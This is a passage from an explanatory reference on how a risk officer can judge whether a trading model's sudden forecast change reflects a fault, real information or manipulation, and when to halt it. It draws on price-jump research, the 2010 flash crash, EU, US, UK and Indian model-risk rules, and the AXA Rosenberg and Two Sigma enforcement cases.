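These numbers are illustrative. Suppose the feeds agree and the officer is leaving manipulation out for now. One in five of the firm's past sudden changes turned out to be a fault, so the odds of a fault start at 1 to 4. Jitter removes 60% of faulty outputs but only 15% of genuine ones, so an output is four times as likely to disappear if it is faulty. Related prices stay still in 90% of faults and 30% of genuine cases, so this is three times as likely with a fault.

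| Evidence | Multiplier | Odds of fault to information | Probability of a fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past record | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Output disappears under one-tick jitter | 4 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| No confirming move elsewhere | 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

A confirming move would have been stronger evidence than its absence. It occurs in 10% of faults and 70% of genuine cases, so it would have divided the odds of a fault by seven and lowered the probability to 12.5%.

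The firm can estimate the multipliers by replaying days with known news and by putting deliberate faults into a copy of the model. Deliberate faults may be easier to detect than accidental ones, but few firms will have many accidental faults to count. If jitter removed the output in six of ten past faults, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. Even if every other number is exact, the final probability could then range from 57% to 81%.

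Adding manipulation back as a possible cause also changes the probabilities. Suppose manipulation is initially half as likely as a fault, jitter removes 30% of manipulated outputs, and 90% of manipulated outputs have no confirming move elsewhere. The odds of fault to information are still 3 to 1, but the probabilities become 63% for a fault, 21% for information and 16% for manipulation.

### When the clues are not independent

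Multiplying the evidence from the two clues assumes that, for a given cause, one clue doesn't help to predict the other. That assumption is doubtful here, because genuine information that is too weak to survive a one-tick change is probably also too weak to move related shares.

Suppose 60% of the genuine signals that disappear under jitter have no confirming move, compared with 30% of genuine signals in general, while the figure for faults stays at 90%. The second multiplier is then 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the odds of a fault end at 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If the share among those genuine signals were also 90%, the second clue would add nothing and the probability of a fault would stay at 50%.

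The firm should therefore estimate the second multiplier only from past cases with the same jitter result. If it has too few such cases, it can report the range from 50% to 75%. The same problem arises when several alarms have one source. If five models share a feed, one bad record can set off all five alarms, and the officer should count them as roughly one clue.

### Why a missing headline is weak evidence

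Research on price jumps suggests that the lack of a headline at 10:42 hardly changes the odds of a fault. In *Stock price jumps*, Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008) matched one-minute price changes in US shares with news about each company. They defined a jump as a change more than four times the average size over the previous two hours. A typical share had seven or eight jumps a day, but only one news item every three days.

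Later studies used stricter definitions and had similar results. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, identified 106,680 clusters of jumps in 300 shares over five years, after removing market-wide events. Only 1,073, or 1%, began close to company news. Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024), in *Riding Wavelets*, found that 4.3% of 37,452 jumps occurred within three minutes of news.

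Bouchaud co-authored all three studies, so they aren't fully independent. But *So Many Jumps, So Few News*, a working paper that uses a different news feed, also reports that the vast majority of jumps have no identifiable public news. It adds that most relevant news quickly leads to a jump, whereas Joulin and colleagues found that most news items caused no jump, perhaps because they counted any substantial headline that named the company.

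A missing headline is weak evidence of a fault. In *Riding Wavelets*, 95.7% of jumps had no headline. If the same is true of genuine moves, and faulty outputs never coincide with a headline, a missing headline multiplies the odds of a fault by 1/0.957, or about 1.04. Genuine moves presumably have headlines more often than jumps in general, but even if one in five did, the multiplier would be only 1.25.

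Finding no news behind a price move is more informative when the market is closed. Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, in *Information, trading, and volatility*, found that identifiable news accounted for 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight but 12.4% during trading hours. Finding no news is also more informative when a whole market moves sharply. Baker, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?*, read next-day newspaper accounts of more than 8,000 large daily moves in 19 countries and concluded that such moves have become easier to trace to news over the past century.

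The officer should check political and economic news as well as company headlines. On 24 September 2019, 248 of the shares that Aubrun and colleagues studied jumped in the same minute, when Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump. A feed of company news would not have shown the cause. The officer can also quickly check a calendar of economic releases. In *Interpretable Systematic Risk around the Clock* (2026), a language model matched market-wide jumps to news, and about 68% of the jumps it attributed to economic news happened around a scheduled release.

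### What the shape of a jump can add

Price jumps that come with news tend to look different from those that don't. Marcaccioli and colleagues found that volatility began to rise up to 75 minutes before the average jump without news, while jumps with news came abruptly. Given one jump of each type, their method would identify which was which about 72% of the time using only the shape of the volatility around each jump, compared with 50% for guessing.

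This is of limited use at 10:42, because the method also needs the volatility after the jump. There are also exceptions. Leaked news can cause a gradual build-up, and Marcaccioli and colleagues point out that typing errors and rogue algorithms can cause abrupt jumps without news. Another firm's broken algorithm could therefore look like a news event.

One-minute data may also exaggerate the number of jumps. *Fact or friction* (Christensen, Oomen and Podolskij, 2014) examined individual orders and found that many apparent jumps were bursts of small moves. It estimates that true jumps account for about a tenth as much price variation as earlier studies had suggested. The officer should check the order-by-order record before concluding that a price moved all at once.

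Jumps in other shares are also weaker confirmation than they seem. Aubrun and colleagues found 16,127 jumps that occurred in the same minute as a jump in at least one other share. They argue that many of these spread by contagion, in which one share jumps for no outside reason and traders in other shares react as if the jump were news. In about 20% of these joint jumps, every share had the volatility pattern typical of a jump without news. Most of those involved only two shares, but one involved 87.

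Joulin and colleagues suspect that price jumps without news happen when orders briefly disappear from the order book, so that ordinary trading moves the price a long way. They doubt that private information is the cause, because an investor who knows something valuable would hide it by trading in small pieces. They also found that unusually large trades were not behind the largest jumps.

But their argument applies to price jumps, and at 10:42 the forecast fell before the price did. Investors who had worked out that the manufacturer was losing its biggest customer would probably sell gradually, which might leave faint traces in the order book but no headline. A learned model could respond to those traces, so the officer can't rule out private information just because the price hadn't jumped.

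### Whether the price move lasted

Real information should move the price permanently, while the effect of temporary buying or selling pressure should fade. Hasbrouck (1991), in *Measuring the Information Content of Stock Trades*, measured this with a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predict each trade and each change in the quotes from recent ones. The equations show how far the quotes move after the unpredicted part of a trade, and the change that remains once they settle measures the trade's information.

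In a sample of New York shares, trades took a long time to have their full effect on prices. The lasting effect grew with trade size, but less than proportionally, and trades made when the spread was wide moved prices more. *The Summary Informativeness of Stock Trades*, a second paper by Hasbrouck, split the lasting variation in prices into a part related to trades and a part that was not.

*What moves stock prices?* (Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of the same method. An unexpected burst of buying raises a price by 0.90% at once, but the price later settles 0.45% above where it started. Half of the initial rise was therefore information and half was noise. By the paper's equations, the price is still up 0.74% after one period and 0.60% after two, so anyone who checks too early will overestimate the information.

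They applied a fuller version to daily returns of US shares from 1960 to 2015, separately for each share and year. The average shares of the variance were:

| Source of variation | Share of daily variance |
| --- | --- |
| Public information about the company | 37% |
| Noise | 31% |
| Private information about the company | 24% |
| Market-wide information | 8% |

Noise makes up a larger share of price movements within the day. Brogaard and colleagues put that share at about 82%, but they extrapolated the figure from Hasbrouck's estimates for 1989.

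The 37% is compatible with the finding that most jumps have no news, because Brogaard and colleagues inferred public information from returns and trading rather than by matching prices with headlines. They counted a lasting price change as public information if neither the market's return nor trading in the share explained it. They counted the lasting effect of trading as private information, even when a public announcement had prompted the trades, so they acknowledge that their estimate of private information is an upper bound.

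These methods work on thousands of price changes, but the risk officer has only one. Suppose the manufacturer's shares cost $10 and typically move by 2% a day. The three-tick fall was then 30 basis points. An hour later, the price would be 30 basis points lower if the fall was lasting than if it was temporary, but ordinary trading would typically have moved it by 78 basis points. The price after an hour therefore barely changes the odds that the fall was lasting.

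Subtracting the movement of similar companies' shares removes some of that noise. The firm can also average over 100 similar, independent signals, which reduces the typical error after an hour from 78 to about 8 basis points, small enough to detect a difference of 30. The check is therefore much better at showing whether a type of signal tends to be real than at explaining one event.

### When other traders confirm an error

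The price may also keep falling because the firm and its competitors are selling. If several firms run similar models, one model's mistaken sale can lower the price enough to make the others sell, and the forecast of a fall comes true. The officer should check whether the firm's first order came before the fall began, and rerun later forecasts with the estimated effect of the firm's own orders removed. The firm can't remove the effect of its competitors' orders, because it doesn't know which orders are theirs.

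The rise in share prices that followed a false post about a tariff pause in April 2025 would have passed almost every quick check. Independent feeds would have shown the same rise, shares rose across the market, and a rise of several per cent was too large for a one-tick change to hide. Tracing the post to its source would have helped most, because it came from a little-known account, not the White House.

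Waiting could have misled the officer too. President Trump did announce a 90-day pause two days later, and shares rose sharply. Prices at the end of that week would have made the first rise look justified, although the post behind it was false.

In August 2007, similar portfolios led to heavy losses without any false news. Many funds that picked shares with statistical models lost money over three days, even though they had hedged against market-wide moves. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo of MIT couldn't see the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy that bought recent losers and sold recent winners. It lost money on the same three days and recovered most of it on the fourth. Khandani and Lo suggested that one or more large funds had sold quickly, perhaps to raise cash, and had moved the prices of shares that other funds also held.

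If that is right, a fund's model could have lost money even though its data and code had no faults. Many related shares moved together, so checking them would have made real news seem more likely. Anyone who checked on the third evening would have found that the moves had lasted. The rebound was the clearest sign that the moves had little to do with the companies' value, but some funds had already cut their positions by then.

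### Why profit and loss is slow evidence

Losses as extreme as those of August 2007 quickly show that something has changed, but not what. Ordinary losses are weak evidence of a change, because even a model with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2, which is very good, loses money on about 45% of days.

The last section's rule for the standard error of a Sharpe ratio, roughly 1/√T after T years, also gives the time needed to tell a ratio of S from zero. In a one-sided test at the 5% level, the measured ratio must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For a model with a true ratio of S to pass 80% of the time, S must be another 0.842 standard errors higher. This gives:

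T = (1.645 + 0.842)² / S² ≈ 6.2 / S²

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 25 years |
| 1 | 6.2 years |
| 2 | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 62 trading days |
| 10 | 16 trading days |

A two-sided test, which also allows for ratios below zero, needs 7.8/S² years. Both formulas assume independent returns and a steady ratio.

Detecting a failure from profits and losses takes just as long. If a model with a ratio of 2 stops working completely, detecting it with the same reliability takes about a year and a half. If the ratio only halves, from 2 to 1, the difference to detect is 1, which takes about six years. Even for the fastest models in the table, detection takes weeks, so we can't use profits and losses to determine what happened at 10:42.

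### What only a regulator can check

If the firm's checks don't rule out manipulation, a regulator can find out who placed the vanished orders and whether that trader profited elsewhere. A case in India shows how, although the allegation is still under investigation and concerns a share index, not a learned trading model.

Since 3 August 2026, India has set the closing prices of more than 200 shares in a short auction. Traders enter orders between 3:20 and 3:30 pm, and the closing price is the one at which the most shares can trade, according to Outlook Business' *Explained*. The exchange calculates an indicative price during the auction. Options on the Sensex index were due to expire on 13 August, and their payout depended on that day's close. The index's indicative level spiked during the auction, and the index closed at 78,079.96, about 0.3% above its level before the auction.

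The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) alleges that Copthall Mauritius Investment, a unit of JPMorgan, placed large buy orders to raise the close and increase the value of its options. According to NDTV's *Market Regulator Bans JPMorgan Unit From Trading Over Sensex Price Rigging*, the orders totalled 3.17 million shares, nearly 12 times the next largest participant's, and Copthall cancelled almost a third of them. SEBI also accuses a local broker, Mansi Share and Stock Broking, of placing sell orders for 1.28 million shares and cancelling nearly all of them.

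Another firm watching the auction might have seen the price spikes and the total shares on each side. It could not have known that one participant had placed so many of the orders, or that the same participant held options that would gain. SEBI could match the order records with the options records. Shetty and Chakraborty, in *Sebi's swift action against JPMorgan unit seen as warning to traders*, add that the short auction makes this easier, because officials can follow each order as a trader enters, changes or cancels it.

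The records don't show what Copthall intended. More than two thirds of its orders stayed in place, so the cancellations alone don't prove that it didn't want to buy. JPMorgan declined to comment, but Business Standard's *JPMorgan India unit to argue that any regulatory breach was technical* (2026) reported the unit's likely defence. Business Today's *CAS case* reports that SEBI's interim order called for a separate, detailed examination of the trades. SEBI has since lifted the trading ban, but its investigation continues, according to Business Standard's *India lifts ban on JPMorgan Chase & Co unit in index manipulation* (2026).

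Regulators can also link accounts that look unrelated to a firm that sees only the trades. In a separate case, The New Indian Express's *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports SEBI's claim that two related entities used alternating futures trades to distort prices and profit from options.

SEBI's surveillance also uses machine learning. The journalists Chakraborty and Bhatia report, citing an unnamed person, that an alert from these tools was among the factors behind the Copthall case, and that SEBI acted within six days of the suspicious activity. They also describe a risk that someone could manipulate the data SEBI's models learn from, for example by filling social media with bot posts. SEBI still requires officials to review its systems' output, so a regulator who gets an unexpected alert has to ask much the same questions as the risk officer at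 10:42.

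## Deciding whether to stop the model, and what the rules require

At 10:42 the risk officer may have to decide whether to stop the model before knowing why its forecast changed. Stopping a sound model gives up the profit it would have made and may leave other positions unhedged. Call that cost C, and call the loss from letting a faulty model run L. If the probability of a fault is p, halting costs (1 − p) × C on average and continuing costs p × L. The firm should therefore halt when:

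p > C / (C + L)

If C is $0.2 million and L is $2 million for the manufacturer's model, the threshold is 0.2/2.2, or about 9%. In the last section's example, one in five of the firm's past sudden changes turned out to be a fault, so p starts at 20%. This is above the threshold, so the officer should stop the model first and diagnose afterwards. Four out of five such halts will interrupt a sound model, but stopping every time still loses less money than letting the model run. Over ten sudden changes, eight unnecessary halts would cost $1.6 million, while letting a faulty model run twice would cost $4 million.

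The answer is different for a bank that uses a model to hedge options it has sold. Stopping the model leaves the bank exposed to every price move, while a faulty hedge may still offset some of them. If C is $1.5 million and L is $0.5 million, the threshold is 75%, so the bank should usually keep the model running while it diagnoses the problem.

### Estimating the costs and restarting

The officer should include in p every cause that would make continuing expensive, which means manipulation as well as faults. The last section's example ended with a 63% probability of a fault and 16% of manipulation. If both would cost the bank about the same, p is 79%, slightly above its threshold, and the bank should stop the model. But if the two clues overlap as much as they did in that section's second calculation, p is only 65% and the bank should continue. The bank's decision therefore depends on how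 much the clues overlap, which nobody can measure in a few minutes. The trading firm should stop in either case, because both figures are far above its 9% threshold.

L should be an average loss that includes rare disasters. If a faulty model usually loses $0.5 million but loses $30 million one time in twenty, L is about $2 million. A position limit that caps the loss at $0.5 million would raise the trading firm's threshold for stopping the model from 9% to 29%. The officer could then leave the model running at p = 20% while checking it.

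The firm can use the same rule to decide when to restart. Suppose it has halted its model, and the forecast stays near −2.4 when a program moves the input prices by a tick. With the last section's illustrative rates, p falls from 20% to 10.5%, which is still above the 9% threshold. If related shares are falling too, p drops below 2% and the firm can resume. Quick checks also reduce the profit lost to a halt by making it shorter.

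The firm should agree on C, L and the threshold before anything goes wrong. A trader who halts a profitable model may lose part of a bonus, while the firm or its clients bear most of the loss from a faulty one. The person with the authority to stop the model should therefore not have pay that depends on its profits.

### Responses short of a full halt

If costs are proportional to position size, halving the model's positions never has a lower average cost than both continuing and halting, because its average cost is exactly halfway between theirs. Smaller positions make more sense when losses grow faster than size, as they do when large orders move the price, or when a full halt would break a contract. A hedging model is an exception, because a smaller hedge leaves the bank with more risk.

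A market maker can widen its quotes. On a $10 share, quotes one cent apart protect it if its estimate of the share's value is wrong by up to 5 basis points. Quotes three cents apart protect it against errors of up to 15 basis points. But the market maker will trade less often, and other traders can still profit from a larger error.

The bank could also switch to a simpler fallback model. Suppose the fallback hedges less precisely, which costs the bank $0.3 million if the main model was sound. If the main model was faulty, the bank still loses $0.1 million with the fallback. The table shows the average cost of each choice.

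| Probability of a fault | Continue | Use the fallback | Halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | $100,000 | $260,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 50% | $250,000 | $200,000 | $750,000 |
| 75% | $375,000 | $150,000 | $375,000 |
| 95% | $475,000 | $110,000 | $75,000 |

The fallback costs the least whenever p is between 43% and 92%, so the bank no longer needs to know whether p is 65% or 79%. This works only if the fallback doesn't share the fault. A second model that uses the same broken feed won't help, and neither will one that nobody has tested for a year.

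The firm also needs to define a full halt. At a minimum, it stops sending orders and cancels those still waiting, but keeps the position it already has. Closing a $1 million position immediately costs about $400 in price impact if the share trades $1 billion a day and about $4,200 if it trades $10 million a day, by the square-root estimate with 2% daily volatility. Whether to close the position is a separate decision from the halt, and closing may still be right if the model's last orders were wrong.

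European supervisors expect firms to plan such responses. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) describes alerts that trigger a pre-defined action for one share, one market, one client or the whole algorithm. These actions can go as far as withdrawing from the market and using a kill switch. Both the trader and a risk function independent of the trader have to monitor the algorithm in real time, and ESMA does not regard the head of the trading desk as independent.

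### When many firms stop at once

The halting rule includes only the firm's own costs, but if many firms halt at once, they can damage the market. Suppose ten market makers each bid for 1,000 shares of a $10 stock at every one-cent price step. A sale of 20,000 shares uses up the bids at two prices and lowers the best bid by 20 basis points. If eight of the market makers halt, the same sale uses up the bids at ten prices and lowers the best bid by 100 basis points, which may cause the other two to halt too.

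Something like this happened on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), traces the fall to a large automated sale of stock-index futures in an already nervous market. As prices dropped, many firms' systems paused automatically so that staff could assess the situation. Some market makers then widened their quotes, others offered fewer shares, and many withdrew completely.

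WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that internalisers, which normally fill customers' orders themselves, sent most orders to the exchanges instead. With so few buyers and sellers left, some trades took place at stub quotes, placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at. Some shares traded for less than a cent and others for as much as $100,000. About 8,000 shares and similar securities fell 5% to 15%.

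The regulators' preliminary findings were more cautious about the cause. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the regulators saw a severe mismatch in liquidity (the supply of willing buyers and sellers), which electronic market makers may have worsened by withdrawing. They also mentioned automated stop-loss orders, which sell when a price falls below a set level. A stop-loss order is a kind of halting rule that adds to the selling, whereas a market maker's halt removes buyers.

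The firms may still have been right to stop trading. Many of them couldn't tell whether their data were correct, and a faulty model that keeps selling also harms the market. An exchange can solve part of the problem by pausing trading for everyone at once, so that nobody has to sell into an empty order book. During the crash, the futures exchange paused trading in the main stock-index contract for five seconds, and the contract's price began to recover soon afterwards.

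Regulators then extended the idea to individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes new circuit breakers that stopped trading in a share across all US exchanges for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. Price bands have since replaced them.

Firms can also choose triggers that are less likely to go off together. A disagreement between one firm's two data feeds usually stops only that firm, while a large fall in the market can stop every firm that uses the same threshold. When the trigger is a market fall, widening quotes or reducing order sizes does less harm than withdrawing completely. A regulator that can see many firms' plans should check how many firms would stop at the same price.

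### Controls that act before anyone decides

Pre-trade controls act faster than any risk officer. ESMA lists five kinds that EU firms must normally have: a band of permitted prices, a maximum value per order, a maximum number of shares per order, a limit on messages to the exchange, and a throttle on repeated automatic orders.

At 10:42 the manufacturer's model sent twelve sell orders in half a minute. Suppose each was for 4,000 shares at $10. Each $40,000 order would pass a maximum order value of $50,000, even though the twelve total $480,000. When an algorithm splits one large order, ESMA expects limits to apply to the total as well as the pieces. But the model generated each of these orders from a new forecast, so there was no large order to check. The throttle could have stopped the rest if the firm had set it to block further sales after, say, the third.

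ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, and traders can't override it without a prior review of the limit. A soft block has a lower limit and warns the trader, who can still send the order. EU firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones.

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a basket worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of European shares before the trader cancelled the order, and Nordic share prices fell sharply. The trader had dismissed a warning window without having to read every alert in it, and no hard block rejected the whole basket. In 2024 two UK regulators, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank's London unit a total of £61.6 million.

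In response to that crash, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but practices often differed between firms and were not always robust.

The model in this case played no part in the original mistake. In the part of the briefing more relevant to learned models, ESMA expects firms setting pre-trade limits to consider the full range of signals their systems might act on, and it specifically mentions signals from neural networks, reinforcement learning and generative AI. A validator who has measured how much each flip changes the firm's position already has the numbers needed to do this. If the largest flip changes the position by $20,000 and the model can repeat it every five seconds, the model can change the position by $240,000 in a minute, and the firm can decide whether its limits should allow that.

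In the briefing, ESMA also considers it good practice, where feasible, for a firm to measure the market impact of its own orders during the day and adjust its controls accordingly. At 10:42, this check might have shown that the firm was causing part of the price fall its model had forecast.

### What ESMA expects firms to test

The briefing isn't binding, but it explains how ESMA interprets RTS 6, the EU's binding detailed rules on algorithmic trading. Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change. ESMA says they should consider retesting after changes such as adding a new data feed, changing a kill-switch rule, or retraining a machine-learning component.

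A full manual validation every morning is impractical for a firm that retrains its model every night, so the firm needs an automatic set of tests. ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose each retraining moves the forecast for a particular order book by 0.1 basis points in the same direction. After 20 nights the forecast has moved by 2 basis points, as much as the buying threshold of the model in the first section. A validator who compares each version only with the previous one will never see a difference larger than 0.1 basis points. Validators should compare each version with the last one that passed the full set of tests.

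The stress tests in RTS 6 require a firm to show that its systems can handle twice the volume of messages or trades from the previous six months. These tests measure capacity, so a system can pass them and still reverse its decision when one price changes by a tick.

In its guidance on testing, ESMA doesn't ask firms to measure how much a small price change moves a model's output. RTS 6 does require scenario analysis, which could include realistic price changes. But a firm could leave them out and still follow the guidance, and firms that included them might use very different methods.

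For unexplained signals, the briefing emphasizes explanation more than evidence. ESMA concludes from RTS 6 that trading algorithms should be explainable, and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. Explanations help a supervisor reconstruct an incident, but a sensible explanation doesn't show that a signal is real, as with the model that had learned only bid-ask bounce. A supervisor should ask for the explanation, the results on untouched data, and the profit after costs.

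(The EU's AI Act currently adds little. According to ESMA, it doesn't classify algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.)

### What the US agencies dropped in 2026

For fifteen years, US bank supervisors asked banks for something close to the sensitivity test in this reference. The request is in the 2011 guidance on model risk. The FDIC, one of three federal agencies that supervise banks, reproduces that guidance almost word for word in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024). Where appropriate, banks were to make small changes to a model's inputs and check that its outputs stayed within an expected range, since an unexpectedly large change in output could indicate an unstable model. They were also to change several inputs at once, which can reveal interactions that single changes miss, and to repeat the tests periodically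 after the model went into use.

The FDIC text also covers bad results, after which management should consider changing the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. These options roughly match the graded responses above, but they apply before deployment instead of during an incident.

On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, which doesn't mention sensitivity analysis. The table compares it with the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) and the FDIC's fuller text.

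| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small changes to inputs | Test before use and repeat later | Not mentioned |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Theory behind the model | Published research should generally support it | For some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the guidance |

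Under the new guidance, banks should still validate models, normally before first use, and monitor them afterwards. Validation consists of examining the model's design, comparing its outputs with what happened, and monitoring whether it still works as markets and data change. If an urgent business need forces a bank to use a model before validation, the bank should pay more attention to the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

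A bank can still run sensitivity tests, since the agencies leave the choice of tests to the bank. But a validator who asks for time and money to run them can no longer cite a sentence in the guidance that recommends them. Banks also risk less by ignoring the guidance, because the Federal Reserve says that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The agencies can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of model risk.

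The 2026 version makes it easier than the 2011 text did for a bank to justify an order-book model that predicts well for reasons nobody can explain. It mentions tests on data from outside the training sample and from other periods, and it says that theory may not be the most practical way to judge every model.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a network that forecasts prices from an order book but not a language model that reads the same prices and decides what to buy. It doesn't define "agentic", so it is unclear whether it covers a reinforcement-learning trader. The Federal Reserve says only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for systems outside the guidance.

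The guidance also applies only to banks, mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends assessing the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions, but only within one bank, so the assessment wouldn't reveal that ten firms' models all stop at the same price.

### Britain and India

The UK kept the EU's rules on algorithmic trading after Brexit, so firms there have similar duties to test and validate their algorithms. In 2025 the FCA found that technical knowledge in compliance teams was uneven. This limits what new tests can achieve, because someone at the firm has to recognise when a flip-rate curve looks wrong. The PRA has also applied model-risk principles since May 2024, but only to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate capital, which excludes many of the fastest trading firms.

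India's securities regulator, SEBI, places extra duties on providers of "black box" algorithms, whose logic users can't see. Under its February 2025 rules for algorithms offered to retail investors, these providers must register as research analysts and keep a research report on each algorithm. If the logic changes, they must register the algorithm again. If retraining counts as a change in logic, a model that retrains every night could need a new registration every day.

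In a June 2025 consultation, SEBI also proposed guidelines for AI across the securities markets. Firms would have to keep enough documentation to explain, trace and repeat a model's results. Being able to repeat results is the most useful for diagnosis, because replays depend on it.

### Faults that people inside the firm already knew about

All these rules depend on a firm acting once it finds a fault. In two well-documented US cases, people inside the firm knew about a serious weakness and left it in place.

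The first is AXA Rosenberg, which managed investors' money with a quantitative model. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011) explains the error. One part of the model estimated risks, and another, the optimizer, used those estimates to choose a portfolio. In April 2007, two programmers linked the parts without converting the risks to the same units, though some were decimals and others were percentages. A 5% risk that arrives as 0.05 but is treated as 0.05% looks a hundred times smaller than it is. The mistake effectively switched off the model's control of risks that many shares have in common, such as exposure to one industry.

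Nobody independently checked the programmers' code, and simulations before the launch did not reveal the error. An employee found it in June 2009 by comparing a new version of the risk model with the old one. A sensitivity test could have found it two years earlier, because a validator who raised an industry's risk would have seen the portfolio barely change. This reference mostly deals with outputs that respond too much, but this error made the output respond too little, so tests should look for both.

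According to the SEC, a senior official told employees to keep quiet about the error and not to fix it yet. The firm corrected its US portfolios in September 2009 and the others by early November, but didn't tell clients until April 2010 and in the meantime blamed poor results on market volatility. The SEC (2011) later identified the official as Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, who accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the securities industry. The firm and its affiliates repaid clients $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. None of them admitted or denied the findings.

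The SEC's announcement attributes the $217 million in losses to the failure to tell clients until April 2010. The order attributes them to the error itself, which is more plausible because the error went undetected for 26 months. Concealment added some losses, but the order doesn't give an amount. The SEC's *AXA Rosenberg* describes the enforcement actions in this case as the first over errors in a quantitative investment model.

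The second case is Two Sigma, a large New York investment firm. The SEC (2025) found that employees had recognised vulnerabilities in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but that the firm failed to reasonably address them. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

The danger of leaving them open became clear later. The Department of Justice alleges that between 2021 and 2023 a modeller, Jian Wu, secretly changed the parameters of models the firm had already approved, which significantly altered their behaviour. The SEC alleges in *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) that he did this to collect millions of dollars in pay. These allegations are not court findings.

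A simple program could catch such changes by computing a short fingerprint of the model's parameters every morning and comparing it with the approved version's. The fingerprint changes if any parameter does. The FDIC text of the 2011 US guidance says that only approved people should be able to change computer code and that the bank should log every change. The same protection should apply to parameters, because they determine most of a learned model's behaviour.

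Once an employee has confirmed a fault, p is 100% and the halting rule requires stopping the model or switching to a fallback, however large C is, so neither firm needed a better estimate of p. The obstacle was that the people who could order a repair didn't bear most of the cost of delay. A list of known faults helps only if it goes to someone outside the team that built the model.

### The record a supervisor should demand

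For each learned trading model, the firm should keep a one-page record with links to the underlying files.

| Entry | What the firm should write down |
| --- | --- |
| Version | The version now running, the fingerprint of its parameters, who approved it, and every change since the last full test |
| Sensitivity | The smallest random and chosen price changes found to flip the decision, the search methods, and the largest resulting change in position |
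| Evidence for its signals | Profit after costs on untouched data, the number of versions tried, and the placebo results |
| Halting threshold | C, L, the resulting probability, and who estimated them and when |
| Responses | What triggers smaller positions, wider quotes, the fallback model and a full halt, and who can order each one |
| Pre-trade controls | Each limit, how often it blocked an order, and every override |
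| Known faults | Who found each one and when, who must repair it, the deadline, and why the model is still running |
| Sudden changes | The outputs before and after, the checks and their times, the decision, and the cause once known |

The firm takes its starting value for p from the last entry. The overrides are also useful because, according to the FDIC text, a model probably needs revision if people often overrule it or regularly improve its results by doing so.

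A supervisor can check the record by choosing one past event and asking the firm to replay it. If the stored inputs and model version don't reproduce the logged forecast, the firm can't rely on a replay during the next incident.
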